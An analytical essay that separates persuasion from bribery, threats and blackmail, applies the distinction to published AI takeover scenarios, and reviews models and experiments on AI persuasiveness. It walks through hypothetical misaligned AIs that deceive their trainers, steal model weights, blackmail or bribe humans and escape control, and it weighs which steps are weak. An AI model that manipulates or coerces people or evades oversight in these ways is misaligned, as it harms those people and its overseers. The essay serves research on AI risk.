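# Persuasion without leverage, and bribery, threats and blackmail, in AI takeover arguments

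## How does persuasion differ from bribery, threats and blackmail?

Persuasion, bribery, threats and blackmail are ways of getting a person to do something they otherwise wouldn't. Persuasion changes what the person believes or wants. Bribery, threats and blackmail attach a gain or a loss to the choice, so the influencer must already have money, the power to do harm, or a damaging secret. Philosophers and game theorists have studied these differences since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly with robbers, employers and states in mind.

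The same distinctions now matter in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future that humans cannot take back. Some takeover stories involve a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. In some of these stories, the AI system starts with little more than the ability to communicate, and people do things for it. Whether communication is enough depends on what persuasion, bribery, threats and blackmail each require.

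### One clerk, four approaches

Suppose a clerk in a freight office can release a restricted shipment with one signature. The rules forbid it because the buyer has no licence, but the buyer still wants the shipment.

Suppose she tells the clerk that the licence is a formality, the crates hold medical supplies, and a hospital is waiting. He comes to think that signing is the decent thing to do, and he signs. She has changed his view of the shipment without paying him or putting him at risk. This is pure persuasion, which changes only what a person believes or wants and adds no payment or penalty. Flattery and appeals to a shared cause also count, and so does a bad argument or a lie about the hospital.

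Now suppose the clerk finds her argument silly, and she offers him $15,000. He still thinks the shipment should stay where it is, but he signs the form to get the money. A bribe is a benefit offered to someone for breaking a duty. The clerk's employer also pays him to sign forms, but his wages aren't a bribe because they aren't offered for breaking a duty.

She could instead threaten him by saying that some men she knows will burn his van if the crates are still in the warehouse on Friday. To threaten someone is to tell them that harm will follow if they refuse.

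In the last version, she has found out that the clerk faked a reference years ago, and she threatens to tell his employer unless he signs. Blackmail is a threat to release damaging information. To carry it out, she has to know the clerk's secret, but she doesn't need men or petrol.

The money, the men and the secret are all leverage, which is what an influencer must already have to deliver a payment or penalty. A bluff is a promise or threat made without the leverage to carry it out. Credibility is how strongly the target believes that a promise or threat will be carried out if, and only if, the stated condition is met. The "only if" matters because a clerk who expects the men to burn his van whatever he does has no reason to sign.

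In a very similar example in *Is that a threat?*, the philosopher of language Henry Schiller imagines wanting someone else to go to the bank and forge his signature on some paperwork. He lists a bribe, a command, a warning and a threat as things he might say to get them to do it. A command can work through belief or through an unspoken threat. If the clerk's manager orders him to release the shipment, the clerk may sign because he believes he owes his manager obedience, or because managers can discipline people who disobey. Most real orders probably draw on both.

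In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) distinguish persuasion, which changes a person's beliefs about a fixed reality, from incentives, which change the reality that the person responds to. The buyer's argument is persuasion, while her other three approaches are incentives. Her offer of money, for example, means that refusing her costs the clerk $15,000 he could have had, when before the offer it cost him nothing.

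*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) instead groups incentives, persuasion and deception as three kinds of manipulation. This grouping makes sense for a company that wants to protect its staff from all three at once. It is less useful for working out what an influencer needs to have, because someone with no money and no secrets can still argue and lie but cannot pay. The disagreement is mostly about the umbrella term, since both schemes treat incentives as a separate category.

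### What it takes for the clerk to sign

A simple inequality covers all four versions of the story. A person complies when

*v* + *bB* + *tH* > *c*

In this compliance condition, *v* is what the act itself seems worth to the person, and *c* is its expected cost to them. *B* is the size of the payment, and *H* is the size of the threatened harm. The weight *b* is the chance the person assigns to payment if they comply, minus the chance they assign to it if they refuse. The weight *t* is the chance they assign to the harm if they refuse, minus the chance they assign to it if they comply.

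It comes from comparing the clerk's total if he signs with his total if he refuses. If he signs, he gains *v*, bears *c*, and expects some chance of the payment and some chance of the harm. If he refuses, *v* and *c* drop out, but he may still expect some chance of the payment (perhaps the buyer hands out money to the whole office) and some chance of the harm. Subtracting the second total from the first leaves only the difference that signing makes to the expected payment and harm, which is why *b* and *t* are differences. If the clerk is sure the buyer will pay him either way, *b* is zero, however rich she is.

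In this example, which uses invented figures, releasing the shipment is worth $2,000 to the clerk in itself (*v*), perhaps because he likes to be helpful and wants the crates out of his way. The expected cost to him is $10,000 (*c*), which could come from a one-in-twenty chance of a prosecution and dismissal that would set him back $200,000. The table shows one way for each approach to close the $8,000 gap.

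| What the buyer does | *v* | *bB* | *tH* | *c* | Margin in favour of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $2,000 | 0 | 0 | $10,000 | −$8,000 |
| Argues | $7,000 | 0 | 0 | $6,000 | +$1,000 |
| Offers $15,000, with *b* at 0.6 | $2,000 | $9,000 | 0 | $10,000 | +$1,000 |
| Threatens $30,000 of harm, with *t* at 0.3 | $2,000 | 0 | $9,000 | $10,000 | +$1,000 |
| Threatens an exposure that would cost him $45,000, with *t* at 0.2 | $2,000 | 0 | $9,000 | $10,000 | +$1,000 |

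In the blackmail row, the clerk might think there is a 50% chance that the buyer exposes him if he refuses, and a 30% chance that she exposes him even if he signs. Signing would then lower the chance of exposure by only 20 percentage points, so a $45,000 harm gives him only as much reason to sign as a certain $9,000 loss for refusing would.

Persuasion can work only by changing *v* and *c*. The buyer can make the release look more worthwhile, as with the hospital, or safer. If she convinces the clerk that his chance of getting caught is below 1% instead of 5%, his expected cost falls below $2,000 and he signs, even though his opinion of the shipment hasn't changed. She can bribe him without changing his opinions, but the payment must be more than $8,000 even if he trusts her completely, because *b* cannot exceed 1.

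An influencer can also combine these approaches. If argument lowers the clerk's expected cost by $4,000, a bribe has to cover only the remaining $4,000. After persuasion, a small amount of leverage can therefore be enough, and a bribe may need to be far smaller than the clerk's starting figures suggest.

The closest precursor to this inequality is a March 1959 lecture by the analyst Daniel Ellsberg, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968). It set out a payoff matrix in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept or punish. Ellsberg used "blackmail" loosely, for any influence by threats, including deterrence between states. He noted that threats tend to be implausible because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off. In the compliance condition, that doubt corresponds to a low *t*. Promises have a related weakness. According to the lecture notes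 *Credible Commitments*, someone who makes a threat bears a loss when it fails, while someone who makes a promise bears a loss when it works.

This calculation leaves out a good deal. It assumes the clerk treats a 5% chance of losing $200,000 the same as a certain loss of $10,000, and many people don't. It also puts a dollar value on his conscience, though some clerks would not sign for any amount. The terms can also affect one another. Taking a bribe is a second offence on top of the release, and the money may leave a trail, so the offer can raise *c* as well as adding *bB*. A buyer who offers an expected payment of $9,000 may therefore close less than $9,000 of the gap. A threat can make the clerk so angry that helping the buyer becomes repugnant to him, which lowers *v*.

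### Telling a threat from an offer

In the inequality, *bB* and *tH* have the same effect. An expected payment of $9,000 sways the clerk as much as $9,000 of avoided harm, so something other than the size of the incentive must distinguish an offer from a threat.

The same words can express a threat or an offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that a conditional threat and an ordinary offer have the same logical structure, since in both, one party promises to bring something about if and only if the other acts in a certain way. "Your money or your life" is robbery when a man in an alley says it, but it might be a life-saving offer when it comes from a pharmaceutical company.

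In his influential 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick suggested comparing a proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A threat would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline and an offer would not. Later philosophers refined the test by comparing the outcome the recipient likes less with the baseline. If the clerk refuses the bribe, he does not get the stranger's $15,000, but he would not normally get it anyway, so the bribe is an offer. If he defies the threat, his van is burned, which would not normally happen to a clerk for following the rules, so he ends up worse off than the baseline.

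Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can depend on whether "normal" means what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats a slave every day, and who one day says he will skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because the slave was going to be beaten anyway, but it is plainly a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's answer was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the one without beatings. His other case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, is a drug dealer who will stop selling to a regular, addicted customer unless the customer assaults someone.

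The clerk could easily end up in the same position as the dealer's customer. Suppose a shipping firm has given him $500 every month for years without asking for anything. Now it tells him the payments will stop unless he signs. He has no right to the money, so in moral terms the firm is offering him future payments in return for a favour. But he has got used to the money and will feel its loss, so under Nozick's rule the firm is threatening him.

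Several critics thought the rule gave too much weight to habit or to preference. *Coercion* (2026), a university lecture handout, describes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection, in which a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a poorer offer. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, including those where the usual and the moral baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a good counterexample. Most people would like free electricity, but it would be odd to conclude that a power company coerces everyone whose supply depends on paying the bill. Alan Wertheimer instead made the test openly moral. For him, a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, and it coerces only if giving in is the recipient's only reasonable choice.

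Blackmail is hard to explain with a moral baseline. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone who threatens to report another person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, and the criminal has no moral claim to silence. Some philosophers therefore argue that the wrong lies in unduly linking the report to the demand. The clerk's faked reference raises the same problem. His employer arguably ought to know about it, so exposure would not leave the clerk worse off than he deserves to be, though it would leave him much worse off than he expected to be.

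The clerk's expectations are the better baseline for predicting what he will do. He compares the buyer's proposal with the week he would have had if she had never come into the office, and on that comparison blackmail is a threat like any other. The moral baseline is right for other questions, such as how much to blame him afterwards.

Writers also disagree about whether coercion has to succeed. Nozick says it does, so if the clerk refuses and lets the van burn, nobody has coerced him. Others treat coercion as a technique that may or may not work. A threat doesn't have to succeed to count as a threat, so the buyer threatened the clerk as soon as she mentioned the van and he understood what she meant.

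### Hard cases

Praise can be either persuasion or a bribe. If the buyer tells the clerk that he is the only competent person in the building, and she would have said so whatever he did, the compliment doesn't reward him for signing. It may put him in a mood to help, which raises *v*, so Dassanayake and colleagues list basic compliments under persuasion. If she instead says she will mention his helpfulness to the regional director once the crates are out, the praise depends on his signature, and the director's good opinion may lead to a promotion. Her offer is a bribe even though no money changes hands, because it gives him a benefit for breaking a duty. It also takes leverage, because the buyer needs some access to the director. If the clerk thinks he would get the praise even after refusing, *b* is zero and the praise can work only by changing how he feels.

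Warnings are harder to classify. Schiller describes two people at opposite ends of a rope bridge. One starts to cross, and the other shouts that the bridge will break. The shout gives the walker a reason to stop, just as a threat would, but the person shouting has added no danger. In terms of the inequality, a sincere warning about what refusal will bring changes *v*, because avoiding a harm that was coming anyway makes the act worth more, whereas a threat adds *tH*. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* describes a threat as both a commitment to do something and an attempt to direct the hearer, and treats a warning as a different kind of speech act.

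Speakers blur the difference between a warning and a threat, sometimes on purpose. The buyer might say that her brother-in-law has a terrible temper and has been waiting for those crates for a month. If she has no influence over him, she may be kindly warning the clerk. If her brother-in-law does what she tells him, her remark is a threat that she can later deny having made. Schiller calls such threats covert and suspects they are more common than open ones.

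Another handout from the same course, *Coercion* (2026), describes several cases based on Nozick's discussion of an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers elect a union. An employer who would rather stay open, and who commits to closing only to sway the vote, is making a threat. An employer who would close anyway and says so only to inform people is giving a warning. The disputed case is the employer who would prefer to close after a union victory but announces this to influence the vote. Nozick leaned towards calling it a warning, because the closure would happen anyway and only the announcement is meant to deter. That seems right for present purposes, because the workers have learned something true about a situation that the announcement did not change.

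The buyer might also lie about the payment, promising $15,000 when she has nothing in the bank. To the clerk, this is the same as the bribe in the table, since *b* depends on what he believes and he believes her. Yet she has changed only his beliefs, which would make it persuasion under Levy and colleagues' distinction. They acknowledge a grey area here, because the way someone frames a blackmail attempt can also affect beliefs about a fixed reality. Dassanayake and colleagues put false offers and fabricated blackmail material into a "combined" category. Nozick held that a successful bluff coerces its target, even though the bluffer had no means of following through.

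It seems best to treat bluffs as separate from both pure persuasion and real leverage. A bluff needs only words, like an argument, but it works by making the clerk believe in leverage that doesn't exist, so it is likely to fail if he asks to see the money before he signs.

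## Which means of influence do the well-known AI takeover stories rely on?

In most AI takeover stories, the AI system starts as software on someone else's computers and needs a person to do something for it, such as physical work, renting a server or signing a document. How it first gets this help shows how much the author expects persuasion to achieve, and how much depends on money, secrets or force.

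The order of events in a story matters as much as which means of influence the AI uses. For example, an AI system can't bribe people with money it doesn't have yet. So the questions for each story are who helps the AI first, why they help, and what the AI already has at that point.

### The stories in order of date

Eliezer Yudkowsky told an early and much-quoted AI takeover story in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He imagines an AI system that thinks far faster than people do but can reach the world only through the internet. It learns to design proteins and orders the matching DNA from commercial laboratories. It needs someone to receive and mix the vials, so it finds at least one person online who can be "paid, blackmailed, or fooled by the right background story". The mixture becomes a primitive molecular machine, which builds better machines.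 Yudkowsky guesses that all this could take about a week.

Yudkowsky doesn't say where the AI would get money to pay someone or a secret to blackmail them with. But the AI needs only one of payment, blackmail or deception, so without money or a secret it can still complete this step if somebody believes its story. It can also search everyone on the internet for an unusually trusting person.

But the AI needs money before it needs this person, because in the previous step it must "email sets of DNA strings to one or more online laboratories". Those laboratories are businesses, and so are the couriers, whom Yudkowsky even suggests paying for faster delivery. The laboratory staff are the first people to help the AI, and they do it for an ordinary fee. The bill might be small, but an AI that starts with only an internet connection has no bank account, and Yudkowsky doesn't say who pays.

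In a second scenario from the same chapter, the first powerful AI absorbs the internet's computers before anyone else's AI can. It then holds back its rivals "by economic domination or covert action or blackmail or supreme ability at social manipulation". Yudkowsky treats blackmail and social manipulation as different tools, and this AI has enormous resources before it uses either. He thinks it would need such tools only briefly, because an AI with advanced molecular machines has no reason to bother with blackmail or economic pressure.

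Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) has less plot and more theory. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary written for an online reading group, Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world:

- intelligence amplification, which lets the AI make itself smarter
- strategizing, which covers long-range planning and outmanoeuvring opponents
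- social manipulation, which wins it supporters, steers what people do and helps it get free of its developers
- hacking, which brings in stolen computers and funds, and is another way to get free
- technology research, which could give it weapons, spying systems or spacecraft
- economic productivity, which earns the funds that a takeover would use up

On this list, money comes from hacking and economic productivity, and force comes from technology research. An AI could be capable of social manipulation without being rich or well armed.

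His takeover scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed" AI that gets better at helping to improve itself. In the second phase it takes over most of that work, its intelligence grows explosively, and it may develop whichever superpowers it lacks. In the third it prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping from human control if it has to. In the fourth it acts openly, perhaps killing everyone at the outset to remove opposition. The AI doesn't need to persuade or bribe the researchers, who are the first humans to help it, because building it is their job.

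By the time Bostrom's AI needs anyone else, it may have every superpower, which he defines as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that can out-earn the rest of the world could easily pay bribes. The hard part is reaching that level, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence must bring a matching increase in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligent AI and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse.

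In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to argue that AI could take over without assuming it has superpowers. He assumes a huge number of AI systems with roughly human abilities. In his example, training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ computer operations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to 300 million copies for a year each. In his scenario, companies use these copies throughout the economy because it is profitable.

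The AIs in Karnofsky's story run on servers that humans can switch off, so they try to acquire property that nobody else controls. Karnofsky suggests they could recruit human allies who would rent servers and buy land in their own names. They could recruit these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or genuine promises. The AIs could then give their allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money.

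He has in mind a promise that the AIs will probably end up in charge somehow, and will then treat their helpers better. The AIs can make this offer before they have any money, but they can honour it only if the takeover works. Suppose a recruit thinks the AIs have a 5% chance of winning, and trusts them completely to reward helpers and nobody else. A reward worth $1 million to her then counts for only $50,000 in the compliance condition. The offer is worth least to the first recruit, because the AIs' chances are lowest before anyone has joined them.

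Threats are harder to explain. Karnofsky writes that "via threats, AIs might be able to get key humans to cooperate with them", and his examples are political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. In one version, the AIs threaten powerful people until they control substantial military resources, then use them to set up a headquarters. They can't make the threats with those resources, because they don't have them yet. The threats might rely on damaging secrets, control of a company's computers, or a bluff, but Karnofsky doesn't say which. His explanation is better in another version, where the AIs already operate drones and other military equipment because humans gave them the job.

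He also considers a world where people are cautious and build few human-level AIs. In that world, a single AI might hack into enough servers to make some copies of itself, recruit a few human allies and start making money. If the steps happen in that order, the AI recruits its first allies before it has any money to pay them.

In a later interview on the Bankless podcast, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky suggested that the first helpers might not need to be paid. A listener had objected that even his AI relied on humans to act in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that getting humans to do things would be an easy way to start, and that many would be "lined up, cheerful to help you". He added, laughing, that Microsoft's Bing chatbot already had its partisans. An AI with volunteers needs no leverage over them, though admiring a chatbot online is very different from building it a factory.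 He expected the AI to need humans only temporarily, since they are slow and it would soon have its own machines.

The most detailed story comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a fictional company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, for 16 hours on 200,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, to try to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable expects Galvanic to train it further on the results, so it repeats certain thoughts while working, and the training builds them into all its future copies. The engineers are the first people to help Sable, but they do so unknowingly and receive only some good mathematics from it.

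Galvanic then releases Sable to corporate customers. The copies start coordinating, steal the file that contains the model, and look for somewhere to run it unwatched. They get 2,000 GPUs, 1% of the number Galvanic used, through what SuperSummary describes as "some combination of cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail, or diverted computing capacity". At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour each, 2,000 GPUs would cost $96,000 a day, or about $35 million a year.

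Most of that phrase describes stealing, either from people's accounts or from the owners of server farms. Blackmail is different because it requires a secret, and SuperSummary does not mention where Sable gets one. Sable later starts keeping files on everyone on Earth, but it first has to tamper with Sable-mini, a smaller model that Galvanic is about to release to the public. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is the notes to a video retelling, quotes the book as saying that Sable's copies "break into Galvanic and overwrite the final distilled weights". The weights are the numbers that make up a model, so the public ends up using a model that Sable designed.

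Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend isolated people, run scams, and earn wages as remote freelancers, using AI-generated video to get through job interviews. By the time Sable bribes researchers and funds laboratories abroad, it has had time to get the money. Yet the plague does not seem to depend on a bribe. The researcher whom the police arrest for it, the most important human helper in the story, seems to have acted on a false belief. He says that his AI suggested the work and that he was trying to make a virus that cured diseases.

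The table gives the first human help in each story and the source of whatever leverage the AI uses then or soon afterwards.

| Story | First human help | Why people help | Source of money, secrets or force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's vials, in Bostrom and Cirkovic | Laboratory staff fill an order, then one person mixes the vials | An ordinary fee, then payment, blackmail or a false story | Not explained |
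| Bostrom's four phases, in *Superintelligence 8* | Researchers build and improve the AI | It is their job | Credited to hacking, economic productivity and technology research |
| Many AIs, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | Allies rent servers and buy property | Manipulation, deception, blackmail, other threats or promises | Money explained by trading and inventions; secrets not explained; force explained only where humans put AIs in charge of weapons |
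| Few AIs, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* | A few allies help the AI make money and get servers | Not specified | First servers credited to hacking; money earned later |
| Yudkowsky's volunteers, in *Transcript* | People do physical work for the AI | They are glad to | None needed |
| Sable, in SuperSummary | Galvanic's engineers train Sable's chosen thoughts into it | Sable deceives them | None needed at first; GPUs mostly credited to hacking and fraud; blackmail material not explained; later money explained by wages and scams |

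### Money, secrets and force

Money is the best explained of the three. Karnofsky's AIs trade on financial markets and develop inventions, and Sable takes freelance jobs. People already do these things from a computer. Karnofsky notes that an AI could rent servers by impersonating a customer, because customers don't usually have to turn up in person. It could also sign a contract digitally and pay from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. He doesn't say how it would open the bank account, but he suggests using human allies for such purchases.

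In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a stock-trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would shut down its stock markets before it let a single trader become that dominant. This is a reasonable objection to an AI that tries to buy up the world economy, but it is much weaker against one that only wants enough money to bribe a laboratory technician, since a few thousand dollars in trading profits wouldn't alarm anybody.

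In stories where the AI gets the money by hacking, this step depends on whether it can break into a cryptocurrency exchange and keep the stolen money, rather than on how persuasive it is. Evidence that people resist AI arguments would then have little bearing on whether the story could happen. Better security at the exchange might do more to prevent the bribe than teaching employees to be sceptical.

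Of the means of influence in these stories, secrets are the worst explained. Yudkowsky's chapter, Karnofsky's essay and SuperSummary's account of Sable all include blackmail, but none explains how the AI learned a particular secret. It could hack a company's email, where it would probably find something embarrassing, or it might learn secrets from the people who use it. Either would work, but the story would have to put the discovery before the blackmail, and the secret would have to be about someone the AI needs, such as the manager of a particular server farm.

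In most of the stories, the AI uses force last. Bostrom's AI invents weapons after an intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky's builds molecular machines after someone has mixed the vials. The main exception is Karnofsky's story, in which AIs threaten leaders. Those threats seem to require some ability to do harm early on, and Karnofsky explains where that ability comes from only in the case where humans have already given the AIs military equipment.

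A story's explanation of how its AI gets money can also be wrong. Sable's freelance income depends on employers believing for months in a worker who exists only on video. A missing explanation, on the other hand, may be easy to supply. Yudkowsky could explain how his AI pays the laboratory by adding one sentence about a freelance job, provided that the AI had time to do the job first. It might have, because his one-week timetable begins when the AI learns to design proteins, and it could have earned the money before then.

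### Does one weak step matter?

All these authors could reasonably reply that they never meant their stories as exact forecasts. Karnofsky calls his account of how AIs might avoid shutdown "necessarily speculative" and offers it as a set of examples. His underlying worry is that a huge population of coordinating AIs would find some way to succeed, even if people blocked the ways he thought of. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2008 that an AI that finds one path blocked will choose another. He also warned that adding details to a story always makes it less likely, although people often find the detailed version more convincing.

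According to SuperSummary's account of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly present only the ending of Sable's story as a prediction. They compare the situation to a chess game against the program Stockfish, where you can't predict its moves but can predict that you will lose. On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose "an especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from several plausible ones.

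This is a good answer to someone who rejects the whole argument because one story has a flaw. Suppose there are ten routes to a takeover that have nothing in common, and each has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If a critic proves that one route is impossible, the chance falls only to 87%. To show that a takeover is unlikely, the critic would have to find flaws in nearly all of them.

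Pointing to ten possible routes is a poor answer if they all need the same missing resource. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance of getting that resource, and each route works two times out of three once it has it. Each route then has a 20% chance of working, but a critic who checks them one at a time won't see that they depend on the same resource. The chance that at least one works is just under 30%. Adding a hundred more routes would not raise it above 30%, because they would all fail without the resource.

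Failing at one route can also stop the AI from trying others. If someone reports a clumsy attempt at blackmail, the company may switch the AI off. In the earlier example of ten unconnected routes, if the AI tries them one after another and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the whole attempt, the overall chance of success falls from 89% to about 33%. Karnofsky recognises that some AIs will get caught, but he assumes that scattered incidents won't make the world stop using AI. His scenario depends on that assumption because it lets the AIs keep growing in number after some have failed.

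It is less clear whether the routes share a missing resource. They don't all need money, since Yudkowsky's volunteers work for free and a deceived helper may not need paying. They don't all need blackmail material, since every author who mentions blackmail also offers alternatives. They may not even all need computers beyond the developer's reach, since Karnofsky suggests that AIs could secretly work for themselves on a company's own servers while appearing to do their jobs.

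The need to act on the physical world is a better candidate. Until the AI controls capable machines, someone has to mix the vials, rent the building or repair the power supply. Some will be doing their ordinary jobs, like the DNA laboratory's staff, and will help anyone who pays the bill. Others will have to do something unusual. If the AI has no money, no secrets and no power to hurt anyone, it must persuade the first of them with words alone. The number of takeover plots someone can write doesn't show whether words would be enough.

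The Stockfish comparison leaves out this difficulty because a chess program starts the game with a full set of pieces. Stockfish can probably give a beginner a large advantage and still win, but it couldn't checkmate anyone with only a king. Similarly, an AI with only an internet connection would first have to acquire the resources it needs, whereas an AI whose developer has already connected it to bank accounts, laboratories and drones has most of them.

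Yudkowsky and Soares mention a faster route that avoids most of Sable's fundraising. They write that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have jumped almost straight from the overnight test to superintelligence. Sable would have had Galvanic's own GPUs, so it wouldn't have needed to steal 2,000 others. But in the published version, robots are already working around the world when Sable becomes superintelligent and starts its experiments with molecular machines. Without the years in which people built those robots, Sable would need another way to get its first experiments done, and it might have to look for someone to mix the vials.

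## How far can an AI move people by argument alone?

An AI system with no money, secrets or weapons can still send messages. Economists have worked out that words alone do little to sway a perfectly rational listener who knows what the speaker wants. In recent experiments with ordinary people, AI systems changed minds more than expert human persuaders did, though participants had little to lose by agreeing.

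### A prosecutor who cannot lie

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked whether a persuader can gain anything from a rational listener who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

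The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full result. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. He can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it points to guilt for all 30 guilty defendants out of every 100, and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to then has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 of the 100, even though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

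The judge's average belief hasn't moved. She thinks 60 defendants are each 50% likely to be guilty and is certain that the other 40 are innocent, which averages out at 30%, where she started. The same holds for any rational listener who understands where the evidence comes from, because a listener who expected the evidence to raise her belief on average should have raised it already. The prosecutor gains only because the judge was going to acquit everyone anyway, so he loses nothing by making her certain that 40 of the defendants are innocent.

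The same arithmetic limits how often persuasion can succeed. Let *p* be the listener's starting belief and *q* the belief at which she will act. If the evidence brings her to *q* in a share *s* of cases, those cases contribute *sq* to her average belief, which has to stay at *p*. So *s* can't be more than *p*/*q*. For the judge, the limit is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If she insisted on being 90% sure, the best possible prosecutor could get convictions in only a third of cases.

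Higher stakes lower this ceiling. Suppose the freight clerk thinks the crates have a 30% chance of going to a hospital. Signing is worth $20,000 to him if they are and nothing if they aren't. If the expected cost of signing is $10,000, he will sign once he is 50% sure, so an ideal but honest persuader could get his signature up to 60% of the time. If the expected cost were $18,000, he would need to be 90% sure, and the ceiling would fall to 33%. Above $20,000, no evidence about the hospital would be enough.

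In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the persuader can't pay the listener or change her payoffs in any other way, so persuasion is the only means of influence. The persuader also can't lie, which makes the model a poor description of a misaligned AI.

### When the speaker can say anything

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows more than the listener and doesn't have to report everything he knows. The listener hears his message and then makes a decision that affects them both. The paper shows that the speaker ends up dividing the possible facts into ranges and revealing only which range the truth is in. The further apart their interests are, the less the listener can learn from his messages.

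Suppose a heating engineer inspects a boiler that needs between 0 and 100 hours of work, with every figure equally likely. The owner wants to order exactly the hours it needs, and the engineer would like her to order 10 more. If he gives a precise figure, she will suspect he has added 10. If she takes off 10, he has a reason to add 20.

He can still tell her credibly whether the job is small or large. Suppose they both understand "small" to mean under 30 hours. She orders 15 hours when he says "small" and 65 when he says "large". If the job needs exactly 30 hours, he would like her to order 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which word he uses. For any shorter job, he would rather say "small". But if he wanted 25 extra hours instead of 10, no dividing line would work. He would describe jobs just below it as large, and she would end up ignoring him.

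A misaligned AI that wants to take control of the world has very different interests from the person it is trying to persuade. If she knew that, she would have little reason to believe anything it told her that she couldn't check. This is an obstacle for an AI whose aims people already suspect.

In both models, the listener knows what the speaker wants. If people instead trust an AI by mistake, it can shift their average belief a long way, even if they reason perfectly from what they think they know. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks the prosecutor's investigation is perfectly accurate. She would then be certain that all 60 defendants it points to are guilty, and her average belief in guilt would rise from 30% to 60%.

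### AI against debaters and canvassers

The most direct comparison between AI and skilled human persuaders comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

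The human persuaders came from five groups:

- 132 ordinary members of the public
- 87 members of the public who had won a four-round online persuasion tournament
- 56 elite debaters who had competed at world championship level
- 43 elite debaters who also had a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments
- professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers

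The experts could research the issues beforehand and compete for cash bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems were leading commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini.

In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved people an average of 13.9 points further than the control conversation did, so someone who started at 40 would end up at about 54. No individual human did better than the AI. The AI moved people 4.6 points further than the elite debaters did in the main analysis, and 6.0 points further in an analysis that compared them only within the first experiment. After coaching, the debaters were still about 4 points behind. The canvassers moved people 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI did.

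The AI also sent messages averaging 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI that had to write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Under these limits, the AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters.

The researchers think the number of factual claims explains this. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slower one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. The number of accurate claims was a worse predictor. Participants were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relationship with whether participants felt the persuader had lied.

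The experiment doesn't prove that extra claims caused the extra persuasion, because the researchers changed the AI's speed and message length together. Long, fast messages might also work by leaving people less time to think of objections. Either way, the AI's advantage depends on people being willing to read a lot of text, and a laboratory manager who gets a suspicious email can stop reading.

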